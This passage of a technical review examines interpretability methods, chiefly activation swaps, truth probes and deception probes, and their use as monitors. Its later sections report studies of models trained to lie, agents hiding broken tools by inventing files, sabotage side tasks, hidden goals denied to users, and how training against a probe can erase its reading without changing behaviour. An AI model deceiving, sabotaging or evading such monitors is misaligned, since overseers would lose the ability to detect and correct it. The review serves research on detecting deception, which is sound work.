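and the sign of $y$ determines the network's decision. On natural inputs, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are always equal, so they cancel and the decision depends only on $h_3$ and $h_4$. Let the base be (1, 1, 1, 1), with output 1, and the source (3, 3, −1, −1), with output −1. Swapping only $h_2$ gives (1, 3, 1, 1), whose output is 1 − 3 + 1 = −1. This is exactly the source's output, even though $h_3$ and $h_4$ still have the base's values.

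On natural inputs, $h_2$ sometimes takes the value 3, but never when $h_1 = 1$. The example doesn't need a dormant entry, because both $h_1$ and $h_2$ vary on natural inputs and each affects the output when changed alone. Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practical networks. It could still arise if the inputs to a layer vary along only a few directions.

Limiting the edit's length doesn't solve the problem either. A swap moves the activation no further than the distance between the base and source activations, but Tanyel and Ayvaz found that such edits can still strongly alter attention.

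### Training swaps to stay close to natural states

Grant and colleagues try to reduce the departure while the method is learning its directions. For each swap, they collect natural activations from inputs on which the concepts already have the values that the swap should produce. In the price task, for a swap that should place an amount between its bounds, such inputs would include amounts that really do lie between their bounds. The average of these activations is the target $t$. The counterfactual latent loss compares the swapped activation with it:

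$$L_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h_{\text{new}} - t \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(h_{\text{new}}, t).$$

The first term penalises distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. The training objective is the ordinary DAS loss plus a multiple of this loss.

They tried this on the price task. Prices vary continuously, so few prompts in the dataset exactly matched a swap's intended values, and they generated a matching prompt for each swap. With a small weight on the new loss, the earth mover's distance fell while the IIA stayed about the same. So in this setting, at least part of the departure was unnecessary for the swaps to succeed.

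They then tested a modified loss on a synthetic task where they knew which dimensions mattered. The data had ten classes arranged on a two-by-five grid, with some noise and correlation between the two grid dimensions. Another 16 dimensions were pure noise. They trained a small network to classify the points and applied the modified loss only to the dimensions that the swap treats as concepts. The table compares directions trained with the usual DAS loss and directions trained with the modified loss alone. Distances are measured over the two meaningful dimensions.

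| Training loss | Earth mover's distance | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 0.032 | 0.997 |
| Modified counterfactual latent loss | 0.007 | 0.9988 |

The distance falls by more than three-quarters, while the IIA barely changes. An experimenter who knew only the two IIAs could not tell how different the underlying states are.

Grant and colleagues tested whether the distance matters for new data by splitting eight of the classes into a tightly spaced group and a widely spaced group. They trained a separate network and set of directions on each group, then tested the directions on the other group. Across 30 training runs, a larger distance during training went with a lower IIA on the other group ($R^2 = 0.73$).

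The correlation is strong, but the effect is modest. The fitted slope is −0.34, so IIA is about 3.4 percentage points lower for each 0.1 increase in the distance. At that slope, the gap between 0.032 and 0.007 would correspond to less than one percentage point. The 30 runs also mix three training objectives (the DAS loss, the counterfactual latent loss and both together), so other differences between the objectives may explain part of the correlation.

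Another weakness is that the target is an average of natural activations, which may not itself be natural. In the ReLU circuit, the average of the two A activations scores zero, so an edit that reached this target exactly would fail to produce class A.

Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller departure lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't rule them out. They have no general method for telling harmless departures from harmful ones, and the loss penalises both.

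### Checks on a successful swap

Their paper suggests several checks that a researcher can run after a swap has changed the output as predicted:

- Measure how far the swapped activations are from natural ones, and compare this with the distance between natural activations.
- Project the swapped activation onto nearby natural activations, and test whether the effect survives.
- Record which later units are active, and look for units or values that natural inputs with the same output do not produce.
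- Repeat the swap in varied contexts.

Researchers have begun to report the distance check. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that the cosine similarity between edited and unedited activations in Gemma 3 always exceeds 0.99. Natural activations typically have a similarity to each other of 0.997 to 1. A value just above 0.99 would fall outside that range, so the 0.99 figure alone doesn't show that the edits are typical. The comparison across token positions is better evidence, because the edits moved the activations about equally far at every position but changed the output at only one. General disruption is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the effect could still come from a hidden pathway specific to that position.

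*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, flags a patched activation when its Mahalanobis distance exceeds 2. This measures distance from the average activation, scaled by how much activations normally vary in each direction. For normally distributed activations with 768 entries, a typical natural example has a distance of about 28, so this threshold would flag almost everything. The library then labels a flagged activation as harmful if the patch changes the output by at least 10% of the original difference. A swap that works through the network's normal mechanism would also meet that condition.

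#### Hidden pathways with known answers

In an ordinary network, nobody knows which successful swaps worked for the wrong reason, so it is hard to tell whether a check is any good. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solve this by adding hidden pathways to four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. Most of the pathways consist of a threshold unit,

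$$\mathrm{ReLU}(u \cdot x - b),$$

where $x$ is the input to a later MLP and $b$ is slightly higher than the largest value of $u \cdot x$ on any test prompt. The unit is therefore silent on all the prompts, but an edit can push it over the threshold. Depending on the version, its output either goes directly towards an answer or drives existing neurons. Running each swap again with the pathways switched off shows whether its success depended on them.

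Liu and Chen used two tasks, subject–verb agreement and the choice between "he" and "she" after sentences such as "The king from Paris said that". They scored each check by how often it ranks a random wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the pronoun task, distance to the nearest natural activation and a similar measure based on the local shape of the natural set scored 0.21 to 0.46. Successes through a planted pathway were closer to natural activations than genuine ones were. On the agreement task, neither measure exceeded 0.62. Liu and Chen suggest that the planted pathways let a small push change the answer, while the normal mechanism often needs a larger one.

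They also tested an algorithm from Grant and colleagues. It takes the part of the swapped activation that projection removes, adds it to other natural activations, and labels that part harmful if the outputs change. Its scores were inconsistent, ranging from 0.23 to 0.87.

Liu and Chen's own check reruns the swap while keeping every later MLP neuron, at the final position, within the range it has on natural inputs with the same output. If the decision depended on a neuron outside that range, much of the swap's effect disappears. The check scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway drove individual neurons outside their normal range, which is the condition it was built to detect. When each neuron stayed within its own range and only the combination was unnatural, the check scored 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. First projecting the later activations onto natural ones raised the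 score to between 0.73 and 0.85 in several settings, but not all.

The experiments also show that DAS readily uses a hidden pathway when one is available. On the pronoun task, when the pathway visibly affected individual neurons, 81 to 100% of DAS's successes depended mainly on it. In GPT-2, Liu and Chen added a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers, which reduced this share from nearly 100% to under 5%. DAS still succeeded in 87 to 89% of cases, compared with 94 to 98% without the penalty. But when they prevented DAS from using the directions that carry the genuine signal, almost all its remaining successes came through planted pathways, even with the penalty.

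Without planted pathways, the check flagged at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions in any model and task. The exception was a form of DAS that had to avoid the strongest natural directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the check flagged about 30% of its successes on the agreement task. The flagged interventions are only candidates, because nobody knows the correct label in an unmodified model.

The low rate for standard interventions suggests that single neurons driven outside their normal range are rarely a problem. It gives little evidence about unnatural combinations, because the same threshold caught at most 2.6% of the wrong-mechanism successes that Liu and Chen had planted as such combinations. Their check also doesn't cover hidden routes through attention, where Tanyel and Ayvaz found much of the excess effect of learned swaps.

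## True and false statements

A probe for truth could alert a monitor when a model writes something that it internally represents as false. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) compared several such probes by how much their directions change a model's output. It tested the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, which are now old models.

Their datasets contain simple true or false statements about facts a language model has very likely learned, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China". Some sets cover the meanings of Spanish words or the sizes of numbers, and others add "not" to existing statements. The negated sets help separate truth from plausibility. In Llama-2-70B, the truth of statements about cities correlates at 0.85 with the log probability the model gives them. With "not" added, the correlation is −0.63, because the model gives "France" a higher probability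 than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in".

To find out where to intervene, Marks and Tegmark gave the model labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then replaced whole activations, one at a time, with those from the same prompt about Toronto. In Llama-2-13B, the answer TRUE became more likely when they replaced activations at three places: the city's name, the end of the statement (its last word and the full stop), and the end of the prompt, where the activation already encodes the answer. They looked for a representation of truth in the activations at the end of the statement.

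### Similar accuracy, different effects

The probes used logistic regression, the mean difference (which Marks and Tegmark call a mass-mean probe) or contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS uses no labels and looks for a direction that separates statements from their negations. Marks and Tegmark warn that the direction found by logistic regression can tilt away from the truth direction to cancel an unrelated feature that overlaps with it. A brain decoder can similarly put weight on a channel that records only the heartbeat, to subtract the heartbeat from the other channels.

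Marks and Tegmark's intervention adds a vector and does not copy a value from a source run. If $v$ is a probe's unit direction and $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the average activations of true and false statements, the vector is

$$\theta = \big(v \cdot (\mu^+ - \mu^-)\big)\,v .$$

Adding $\theta$ to the average false activation gives it the same probe reading as the average true activation. But it raises the reading of every false statement by the same amount. If the average reading is 1 for false statements and 4 for true ones, a false statement with a reading of 2 moves to 5. Swapping with a true statement whose reading is 3.5 would move it to 3.5 instead.

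They also added the vector at several layers. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) reproduced one of the experiments on Llama-2-13B by adding the vector at two token positions in each of layers 8 to 14. The residual stream carries each addition forward, so by layer 14 the total shift could reach about seven times the average gap, unless the layers in between counteract it. Off-distribution states are therefore a greater concern here than in a single swap.

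The test statements were about Spanish words, which did not appear in the training sets. Let $D^+$ and $D^-$ be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) for true and false statements, and $D^-_*$ the average for false statements after the push. The normalised indirect effect is

$$\frac{D^-_* - D^-}{D^+ - D^-} .$$

If $D^-$ is −0.5, $D^+$ is 0.5 and the push raises the average for false statements to 0.35, the effect is 0.85. An effect of 1 means that the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. The opposite edit subtracts $\theta$ from true statements, and its effect is calculated in the same way.

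| Training statements | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
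| Cities and negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mean difference | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The three methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but the mean difference usually had the largest effect. Across the four training sets, it had a larger effect than logistic regression in 14 of 16 comparisons. The advantage was large in the 13B model and much smaller in the 70B model.

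Part of logistic regression's weakness may come from a shorter push. The vector $\theta$ is longest when $v$ is the mean difference, and only 17% as long when $v$ is at 80° to it. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the weakness comes from later layers responding less to logistic regression's direction. As with birth years in Llama-2-7B, pushes of equal length would separate the two explanations.

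The last row of the table casts doubt on the claim that these directions represent truth. The probes in that row were trained on nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. They did worse than chance on some sets of true and false statements, yet the mean-difference direction had effects of up to 0.70. Marks and Tegmark suggest this may be because truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish statements. All the effects in the table come from those statements, so a direction for plausibility could have produced much of the same result. That is less likely for the direction from cities and their negations, because plausibility correlates positively with truth in one half of that data and negatively in the other. Repeating the intervention on negated Spanish statements would have tested this directly.

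### Truth and the prescribed answer

Besides plausibility, the direction might represent answering TRUE rather than truth. In every test prompt, the examples labelled true statements TRUE and false ones FALSE, so truth always agreed with the answer the task called for. The probes were trained on statements without any question, which makes this explanation less likely. A researcher could check by reversing the labels in the examples. If the direction represents truth, adding it to a false statement should then make the model answer FALSE.

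*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies the same confusion in a game where the experimenter controls both concepts. The prompt gives the value of an access flag, 0 or 1, and then someone claiming to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters. Each prompt assigns these letters to 0 and 1 anew, so neither letter always stands for the same value.

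For an ally, the flag's true value and the prescribed answer are identical, so a probe trained only on ally trials gets the same labels from either one. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. For a rival, the two are opposites, so a probe that has learned the prescribed answer will rank the rival trials in the wrong order for truth, even if the activations still contain the true value.

Jayabahu scores probes by AUROC, the chance that a random trial labelled 1 gets a higher score than a random trial labelled 0. Guessing gives 0.5. Suppose a probe gives scores of 0.2 and 0.4 to two rival trials with a true value of 1, and 0.3 and 0.9 to two with a true value of 0. Only one of the four possible pairs is in the right order, so the AUROC for truth is 0.25. The prescribed answers are the reverse, which puts the other three pairs in the right order and gives an AUROC of 0.75. On rival trials, a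 probe trained on allies therefore always satisfies

$$\text{AUROC for the prescribed answer} = 1 - \text{AUROC for truth}.$$

This follows from the labels alone, so it holds for any model. A truth score near zero is therefore the same result as a nearly perfect score for the prescribed answer, and is not evidence that the model has stopped representing the truth.

Jayabahu trained several models by rewarding them for playing the game well, then compared probes trained on ally trials with probes trained on both ally and rival trials. The table shows the probes' AUROC for truth on new rival trials, at the final layer.

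| Model | False answers to rivals | Trained on allies | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, average of three runs | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, different training settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The models in the last two rows never learned to deceive. They gave every rival the same answer, which was false about half the time. Their ally-trained probes followed truth quite well, so when two concepts have identical labels in training, the labels don't determine which one a probe will follow. Testing a probe on more ally trials doesn't show which concept it follows either. With one prompt for Llama-3.1-8B, two probes classified new ally trials perfectly but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials.

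The probes trained on both kinds of trial had about twice as many examples. Some of these were labelled as deceptive, and a monitor may not have such examples for a model that nobody has caught deceiving. The probes could also be reading a copy of the flag's value from the prompt. To test this, Jayabahu had the model work out the value by comparing two quantities. In a Gemma-2-9B model told to deceive rivals, a probe could not read the inferred value up to layer 16 but read it perfectly in later layers. A value stated in the prompt was readable by layer 4, so the probe is unlikely to have been reading a direct copy when the value was inferred.

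### A pair that differs only in truth

A probe that reads the true value doesn't show that the model uses it. A swap can test this only if the base and source are chosen carefully. In the base prompt, an ally asks about a flag set to 1, so the correct answer is 1. The table shows what the model should answer after a swap from each of three sources, depending on what the direction encodes.

| Source | Source's own answer | Direction carries truth | Direction carries the prescribed answer | Direction carries the speaker's role |
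|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally, flag is 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rival, flag is 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rival, flag is 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A swap with the ally whose flag is 0 can't distinguish truth from the prescribed answer, because both change from 1 to 0 and both predict an answer of 0.

When the source has the rival and a flag of 0, it differs from the base in truth but not in the prescribed answer. If the direction carries the prescribed answer, the swap replaces 1 with 1 and the output doesn't change. If it carries truth, the swap turns the base into an ally asking about a flag of 0, and the answer changes to 0. Neither input has 0 as its prescribed answer, so copying an answer from the source can't explain the change.

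The rival with a flag of 1 also gives different predictions, but the truth hypothesis predicts no change there, and so would a direction that has no effect on the output. Only a source that differs in truth but not in the prescribed answer can provide positive evidence for truth over the prescribed answer.

This source must also differ in the speaker's role, because two inputs with the same speaker and different flags always have different prescribed answers. Swapping along a direction for the role would therefore also change the answer to 0. The ally with a flag of 0 rules out that explanation, because swapping only the role would change nothing there. A direction that carries truth should therefore change the answer with both of these sources and leave it unchanged with the remaining one. The experimenter would have to try several layers, because a swap may have no effect once the model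 has computed its answer.

Jayabahu did not run this swap. Copying whole activations from ally runs into rival runs flipped at least 99% of answers in a reward-trained Llama-3.1-8B, but a whole activation carries truth, role and answer together. Deleting the truth direction in Gemma-2-9B did not change the model's behaviour, but a new probe could still read the flag perfectly, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether the model uses the flag.

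Adding the probe directions to Gemma-2-9B's activations was more informative. In the version told to deceive rivals, Jayabahu pushed layer 32 towards 0 or 1 by about 0.7 times the typical activation length. On rival trials with a flag of 1, changing the push from 0 to 1 raised the share of answers of 1 from 16% to 86% along the ally-trained direction, but only from 37% to 52% along the direction trained on both kinds of trial, even though the latter probe reads truth far better. If later layers used either direction as the flag's true value and reversed it for rivals, a push towards 1 should have produced more answers of 0. The results look more like an effect on the answer itself. But Jayabahu applied the same push to every trial and warns that this can't distinguish a truth feature that the model uses from some other bias towards one answer.

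### Interventions on newer models

Bayat Makou and colleagues closely reproduced the original effects for the mean difference on the same, older model, with 0.88 and 0.98 where Marks and Tegmark had 0.85 and 0.97. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) extends the result to other models. Pushing along the mean difference switched the True or False label in almost all cases, except in Qwen, where it worked reliably only on one kind of data.

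The probes may be less reliable than the early results suggested. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) examined 16 models and added a third class for statements that are neither true nor false given what the model learned in training, such as those about invented cities. They found that common probing methods don't give a reliable, transferable truth direction, and in some settings do worse than asking the model. This result is about reading truth, so it doesn't show which direction has the largest effect on outputs.

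A model may also have more than one truth direction. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found some directions that work across many kinds of truth, from definitions to ethics, and others that work for only one kind. Pushing along the specific directions made models more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while pushing along the general direction slightly reduced performance. The general direction would probably be better for monitoring because it covers more cases, but these results don't suggest that models use it to answer correctly.

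Ying and colleagues also trained a probe on prompts that asked for false statements, which made true statements the unexpected ones. Its AUROC on ordinary statements was about 0.28, so it had apparently learned something closer to what the prompt called for than to truth, much like Jayabahu's ally-trained probes.

Labelling someone else's statement as true or false is also a different task from answering correctly, and Marks and Tegmark explicitly exclude correct answering from their definition of truth. Some researchers have reported that pushing a model along a direction made its answers more truthful, but two studies from 2026 did not find such an effect. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, pushing either way along a direction that predicts correctness had similar effects, and the few answers that changed were mostly the same borderline ones. In *Operational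 Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, none of seven methods for choosing a direction consistently improved answers to new questions. The most elaborate method raised its reward in training but then did no better than a random direction of the same size, although that comparison used only 12 tasks.

Studies of newer models don't all measure the same thing. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tests truthfulness in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B by the change in the margin between answers, which can shift without changing the model's answer. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses more informative controls, comparing the truth direction with pushes of equal length along other directions and with the direction along which the model's own answers vary. This last comparison shows how far a push at that point in the model can move the answer, which makes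 a weak effect from the truth direction easier to interpret.

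## Lying on instruction

When a prompt tells a model to lie about a statement, the answer it calls for differs from the truth, so researchers can test whether what a deception probe reads causes the lie. *Decodability is Not Causality* uses this setting in its experiment on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Each prompt contains a factual statement and a truthful, deceptive or neutral instruction, and the model replies "True" or "False". Linear probes can predict the answer the prompt calls for under all three instructions, with the highest accuracy near layer 21. The team made all its edits under the deceptive instruction, at the last token of the prompt. It chose layer 20 because a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features already existed for that layer.

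They fitted a regression on two labels, whether the statement is true and whether it contains a negation, and used only the direction for truth as their probe. It separates true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. But under the deceptive instruction, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth, so we can't tell from this score whether the probe reads the truth or the prescribed answer.

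The team rejected ordinary logistic regression because its most heavily weighted features changed with the strength of the penalty. Only about four features were in both the top 30 under the strongest penalty and the top 30 without a penalty, although both probes classified at least 98% of the training statements correctly.

### Which features change the answer

If $d_i$ is the direction of the autoencoder's feature $i$ and $f_i$ is how active that feature is on the current input, the reading of a probe with weights $p$ is roughly

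$$p \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(p \cdot d_i).$$

The ranking that hardly agreed with the model's sensitivities used only the alignment, $|p \cdot d_i|$. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activity of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the reading, while one with an alignment of 0.2 and an activity of 5 adds 1. The team therefore also selected 16 features by their actual contributions. The table shows the effects of deleting different parts of the activation, averaged over five samples of 600 statements. The last column gives the relative change in the probe's reading.

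| Deleted part | Answers flipped | Change in reading |
|---|---|---|
| Whole probe direction | 18.1% | complete |
| 16 features that contribute most to the reading | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| 16 features to which the answer is most sensitive | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Deleting the probe direction flips nearly a fifth of the answers, so the direction does affect the model's output. The features that contribute most to the probe's reading have almost as large an effect as the whole direction. The features that look important from the probe's weights differ from those that matter once their activity is taken into account.

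The team concludes that the features high in both rankings localise the probe direction's effect. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the last column, which shows that deleting these features barely changed the probe's reading. Most of their effect is probably along directions that the probe doesn't read. Their advantage over features that only the probe weights heavily also shrank, to a flip rate of 12.2% against 8.5%, when the team ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half.

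It is also unclear how much the model was lying. In one set of 800 statements, it answered "True" 710 times before any edit, and 40% of its answers were correct despite the instruction to deceive. Deleting the 16 features that were high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. This is partly because only 90 answers were "False" to begin with, but the deletion also flipped a larger share of the "True" answers (12%) than of the "False" ones (4%).

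The team attributes the result to the deletion removing evidence for "True". But if that evidence were about whether the statement is true, a model that lies by reversing the truth should have answered "True" more often. The result fits a signal for the answer itself better, as it did in Jayabahu's steering experiment. Accuracy fell to 33%, so the edit did not make the model more honest.

The method also depends on the autoencoder preserving what the probe reads. When the team tried the method on a Qwen3-8B probe for cheating in computer code, the autoencoder preserved only 26% of the probe's reading. Deleting 50 features flipped 33% of the probe's predictions on the reconstructed activations but only 2% on the real ones.

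### Zero out of eight

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, reports a wider gap between detecting deception and controlling it. The honest prompts ask plain questions, and the lying prompts ask the model to play a character in a story where the correct answer is wrong. Nyoma concludes that deception is "linearly readable but not linearly writable", citing an AUROC of 0.93 for detection and no successes in eight attempts at control.

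These two results come from different methods, though. The 0.93 is an average over probes trained on one model family and tested on another. Activations from different models have different coordinates, so Nyoma replaced each activation with its cosine similarities to 48 neutral prompts. The control experiment instead used the average difference between lying and honest activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

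Subtracting this difference while the model was lying did not restore the truth for any of the eight test facts. Adding it to honest runs never produced a plausible false answer either. The outputs included "Harmony" for Mercury and "Snowfall" for Everest. The addition had seemed to succeed eight times out of eight under a looser criterion that counted any answer without the correct word as a lie.

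Eight attempts are too few to rule out a useful effect. Even if the edit restored the truth 30% of the time, it would still fail eight times in a row about 6% of the time. Trying several layers and strengths on the same facts adds less information than trying more facts. The model is also small, and larger models may not have the same difficulty producing coherent text after an edit.

Nyoma also added a vector at a chosen strength instead of swapping in the reading from an honest run on the same question. Answers such as "Harmony" and "Snowfall" suggest that the resulting states were off-distribution. But even a swap at one position could fail if later tokens attend to the prompt's instruction to lie.

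The direction may not represent lying. All the lying prompts in the main comparison share the story template, so the difference between the averages includes whatever marks a text as fiction. Nyoma got the same result with a direction from a bluffing game.

Another experiment in the same paper did restore some true answers. Nyoma trained GPT-2 Small to answer falsely after a trigger word, then added the honest-minus-deceptive direction at a strength chosen using training facts. The average number of correct answers rose from 7.7 to 10.0 out of 20. The gain is modest, but it is evidence against a general rule that researchers can read deception but not change it.

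### Steering agents that are about to deceive

In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had more success with agents that nobody had told to lie. They gave Qwen3-14B tasks that it could not complete, for example because a tool was broken or a file didn't exist. The agent could report the problem or hide it, for instance by inventing the missing file. For each run, the team identified the first step that revealed whether the agent would report or hide the problem, and used only activations from earlier steps.

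Their detector averages the activations over tokens and steps, then uses a learned nonlinear similarity measure to compare the result with those from 750 honest and 750 deceptive training runs. On 500 new runs, half of them deceptive, its AUROC was 0.894. It was 0.904 when the team left out the last seven steps before the decisive one. The average AUROC rose from 0.51 after one step to 0.80 after ten.

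When the detector flagged a run, the team added a vector to the activation of the latest token at every layer. The vector is the average honest activation minus the average deceptive one, calculated separately for each of five task types and then averaged. The table shows the outcomes for the 264 flagged runs when the vector was scaled to twice its normal length.

| Without the push | Honest after it | Deceptive after it | Invalid after it |
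|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive (216) | 121 | 88 | 7 |
| Honest (48) | 35 | 13 | 0 |

Across all 500 runs, the share of honest outcomes rose from 50.0% to 71.6%. The experiment measures what agents do over a whole task, which is much closer to practical use than a change in the margin between "True" and "False". But the vector is separate from the detector, so its success doesn't show that the detector reads what causes the deception. The push strength was the one that worked best, apparently on the same 500 runs.

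Li and colleagues do not report a control with pushes of equal size along random directions. Disturbance alone may have changed some outcomes, since 13 honest agents became deceptive after a push meant to make them honest. In Luikham's (2026) *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, pushes along six random directions turned an average of 35% of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's spontaneous fabrications into honest answers. A direction learned from instructed lies turned 97% of them honest (28 of 29 scenarios), and one learned from spontaneous lies turned 86% (25 of 29). If random pushes worked as often on Li and colleagues' agents, they would correct about 76 of the 216 deceptive runs. The reported 121 is well above that, but the two settings are too different for this comparison to replace a control.

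Luikham also found that deception was easiest to read on the tokens of the response, but the directions that worked best for steering were learned at the last token of the prompt. A probe for spontaneous deception had a balanced accuracy of 93% on the response tokens and only 53% at the last prompt token, where chance is 50%. The directions for instructed and spontaneous lies learned at the last prompt token were nearly perpendicular, with cosines of 0.05 for fabrication and 0.01 for omission, but both changed the model's behaviour. A probe's failure to read a concept at some position is therefore weak evidence that a direction learned there will have no effect.

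Swaps between lying and honest runs have mostly involved larger parts of the network than a probe direction. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) copies the output of one attention head at a time from a run with the correct answer into a run with the wrong answer. In three models with up to 8 billion parameters, the heads' effects on lying correlated at 0.49 to 0.93 with their effects on sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken view).

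*The Point of No Return* (2026) compares honest and deceptive continuations of the same unfinished reasoning text. A control copies in activations from unrelated deceptive texts to test whether the replacement must come from an honest text. These designs copy activations that the network produced, but they don't test a probe's direction.

### Whether a monitor needs a direction the model uses

One view is that any reliable correlation is enough for a monitor, because it only has to raise an alarm before or after a model deceives someone, not prevent the deception. Among these studies, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence for this view in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on about 153,000 examples from 28 families of texts, labelled by whether the model knowingly states a falsehood. They did not test whether changing the probes' readings changes what a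 model does.

They tested the probes on agents instructed to pursue a hidden side task, such as sabotage, while working for a user. After each action, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". On SHADE-Arena, a set of such tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest language model that monitored only the agents' actions. On another set, BashArena, the AUROCs were 0.980 and 0.976.

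The practical difference was larger at a low false-alarm rate. When both flagged 1% of innocent steps, the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than Kimi K3, a language model used as a monitor. The team set these thresholds on the test data itself.

In this procedure, the probe reads activations from a question and answer that the experimenters inserted after the agent had acted. These activations cannot have caused the action the probe helps to detect, and a swap there could affect only what the agent does next. The probe can therefore detect sabotage with high accuracy without reading any step in the process that led to it.

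The probes also worked where the visible text could not reveal a lie. The test used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. The same denial can be a lie from one model and true from another. The probes' AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five models, and 0.81, 0.83 and 0.63 for the other three. However, comparing the probabilities that the model gave to admitting and denying a lie worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probes.

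The opposing view is that a correlation can break when conditions change, and that a reading on which the behaviour doesn't depend has nothing to hold the two together. Several results show readings coming apart in this way:

- Nyoma added filler to the honest prompts so that they were as long as the lying ones. A probe trained on Qwen and tested on Phi-3 fell from an AUROC of 0.96 to nearly 0. Nyoma could not tell whether the original probe had relied on length or the filler had disturbed Phi-3.
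- Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two existing deception probes on honest texts that shared surface features with deceptive ones, and both raised false alarms.
- Jayabahu inserted responses that stated no value at all, so they could not be lies about it. Probes still distinguished the instruction to deceive from the instruction to be truthful.
- Luikham's probe for types of deception, trained on instructed lies, recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications.

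None of these studies shows that a direction the model uses would have done better. A causal role also doesn't guarantee good detection, because a model may produce the same behaviour in several ways. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes this problem for a feature that is active when a model is about to answer "Mary". A monitor that tracks only this feature would miss cases where the model reaches the same answer through other features. The paper uses this example to warn against choosing features by how selectively they respond, but a monitor that tracks only one of several causal features would miss cases for the same reason.

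The argument for using a causal direction is stronger when the model is trained against the monitor. Suppose developers reward a model for behaviour that happens to include deception, and penalise it whenever a probe detects that deception. Training can remove the probe's reading without changing the output if the output doesn't depend on the probe's direction. If it does depend on that direction, changing the reading will tend to change the behaviour too, although the model could learn to produce the same behaviour another way. Nyoma found that telling models to hide their lies did not make the lies harder to detect with a different measure, based on how many dimensions the activations fill. The paper leaves open whether a model trained to evade that measure could do so.

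Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one of their eight models to promote a fictional company only to business customers. With these customers, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials and flagged 2% of its honest ones. When the prompt said that the user was on the free tier, the probe flagged only 2% of the same false denials. This could be a dangerous blind spot, or the probe could be correct, because the model may not represent the goal as its own when talking to free users. Accuracy figures can't settle this because they depend on how the denials to free users are labeled, which is the point in dispute.

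A direct test would compare probes that predict equally well on ordinary data but differ in how much swaps along their directions change the output. If the probes with larger effects stayed more accurate on new kinds of deception, or after training against the monitor, that would support requiring causal evidence. None of these papers makes the comparison. It would be easiest with the linear probes in *Telling FIBS*, which were nearly as accurate as the more complex ones on most of the larger models. The two views are also partly about different questions. Gupta and colleagues argue that the evidence a study needs depends on its claim, and a claim that a probe detects deception needs different support from a claim that it has found the mechanism.

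### What deception predicts about the output

A swap test requires a prediction of how the output will change, and the concept of "deception" gives less basis for one than it seems to. When a model is instructed to answer falsely, the predicted output is the opposite of the truth, which the model can produce without representing anyone who might be misled. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) reserves "deceit" for misrepresenting known information with the intent to mislead someone and achieve an objective, which may come from the prompt. Under this definition, a false answer alone is not enough to count as deceit, and a deceptive mechanism should respond to whether the answer can mislead its recipient.

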